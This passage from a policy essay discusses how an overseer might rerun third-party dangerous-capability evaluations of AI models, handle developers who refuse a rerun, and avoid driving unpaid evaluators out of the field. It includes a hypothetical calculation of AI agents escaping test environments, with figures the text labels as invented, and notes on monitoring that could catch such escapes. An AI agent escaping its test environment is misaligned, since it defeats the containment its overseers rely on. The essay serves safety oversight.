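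The agreement with the developer should therefore say what happens after a refusal. A short pause for safety could extend the deadline for the redo, as long as the developer keeps the snapshot. If the developer still refuses when the deadline passes, the overseer could publish the original result as unverified, and customers or regulators could treat the model as untested. The evaluator shouldn't be penalized for a refusal it had no part in, but frequent refusals would make the developer's "not found" reports less valuable.

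Repeating a dangerous test also repeats the danger. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment in one of every 1,000 evaluations, and three times as often in a stronger rerun because the overseer gives it better tools. Forty evaluations a year would lead to 0.04 escapes on average, and eight stronger reruns would add another 0.024. The overseer would be redoing only a fifth of the work but raising the expected number of accidents by 60 percent. (All of these figures are invented.)

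The overseer can reduce this risk by running the test in the developer's most secure environment and stopping once the result is clear. To show that the evaluator missed something, the overseer only has to find a gap between their results that is too large to be due to chance, not the most harmful thing the model can do. The overseer also needs good monitoring of its own, especially if it uses a power like the Commission's to switch off the developer's logs, since those logs might have revealed an escape.

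For some biology tests, even a secure rerun could produce instructions that nobody should have. In those cases, an overseer might check only the evaluator's logs and accept that it will catch less shirking.

### Would evaluators leave?

Penalties could drive evaluators out of a field that already has too few. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it gets free access to their models. A nonprofit like this might reasonably stop offering its help if an overseer could fine it $462,000 for a gap it couldn't explain. With no fees to cover the risk of false flags, it would have to pay any fine out of donors' money.

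An overseer could exempt unpaid evaluators from fines and rely instead on publication, loss of access or loss of accreditation. It could also do redos without penalties for the first year, as the researchers in Gujarat did, to learn how common large gaps are before penalizing anyone for them. Paid evaluators could charge more to cover the risk of false flags, about $185,000 a year in the example.

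Whether evaluators stay in the field may depend on the time and access they get rather than on the fee, though. An evaluator given four days for twenty days' work already has a reason to turn down the job, and would have a stronger one if someone might later compare its result with that of a team that had enough time. Before fining anyone for weak effort, the overseer would have to make sure that developers gave evaluators the time and access they needed to do the work they had promised.
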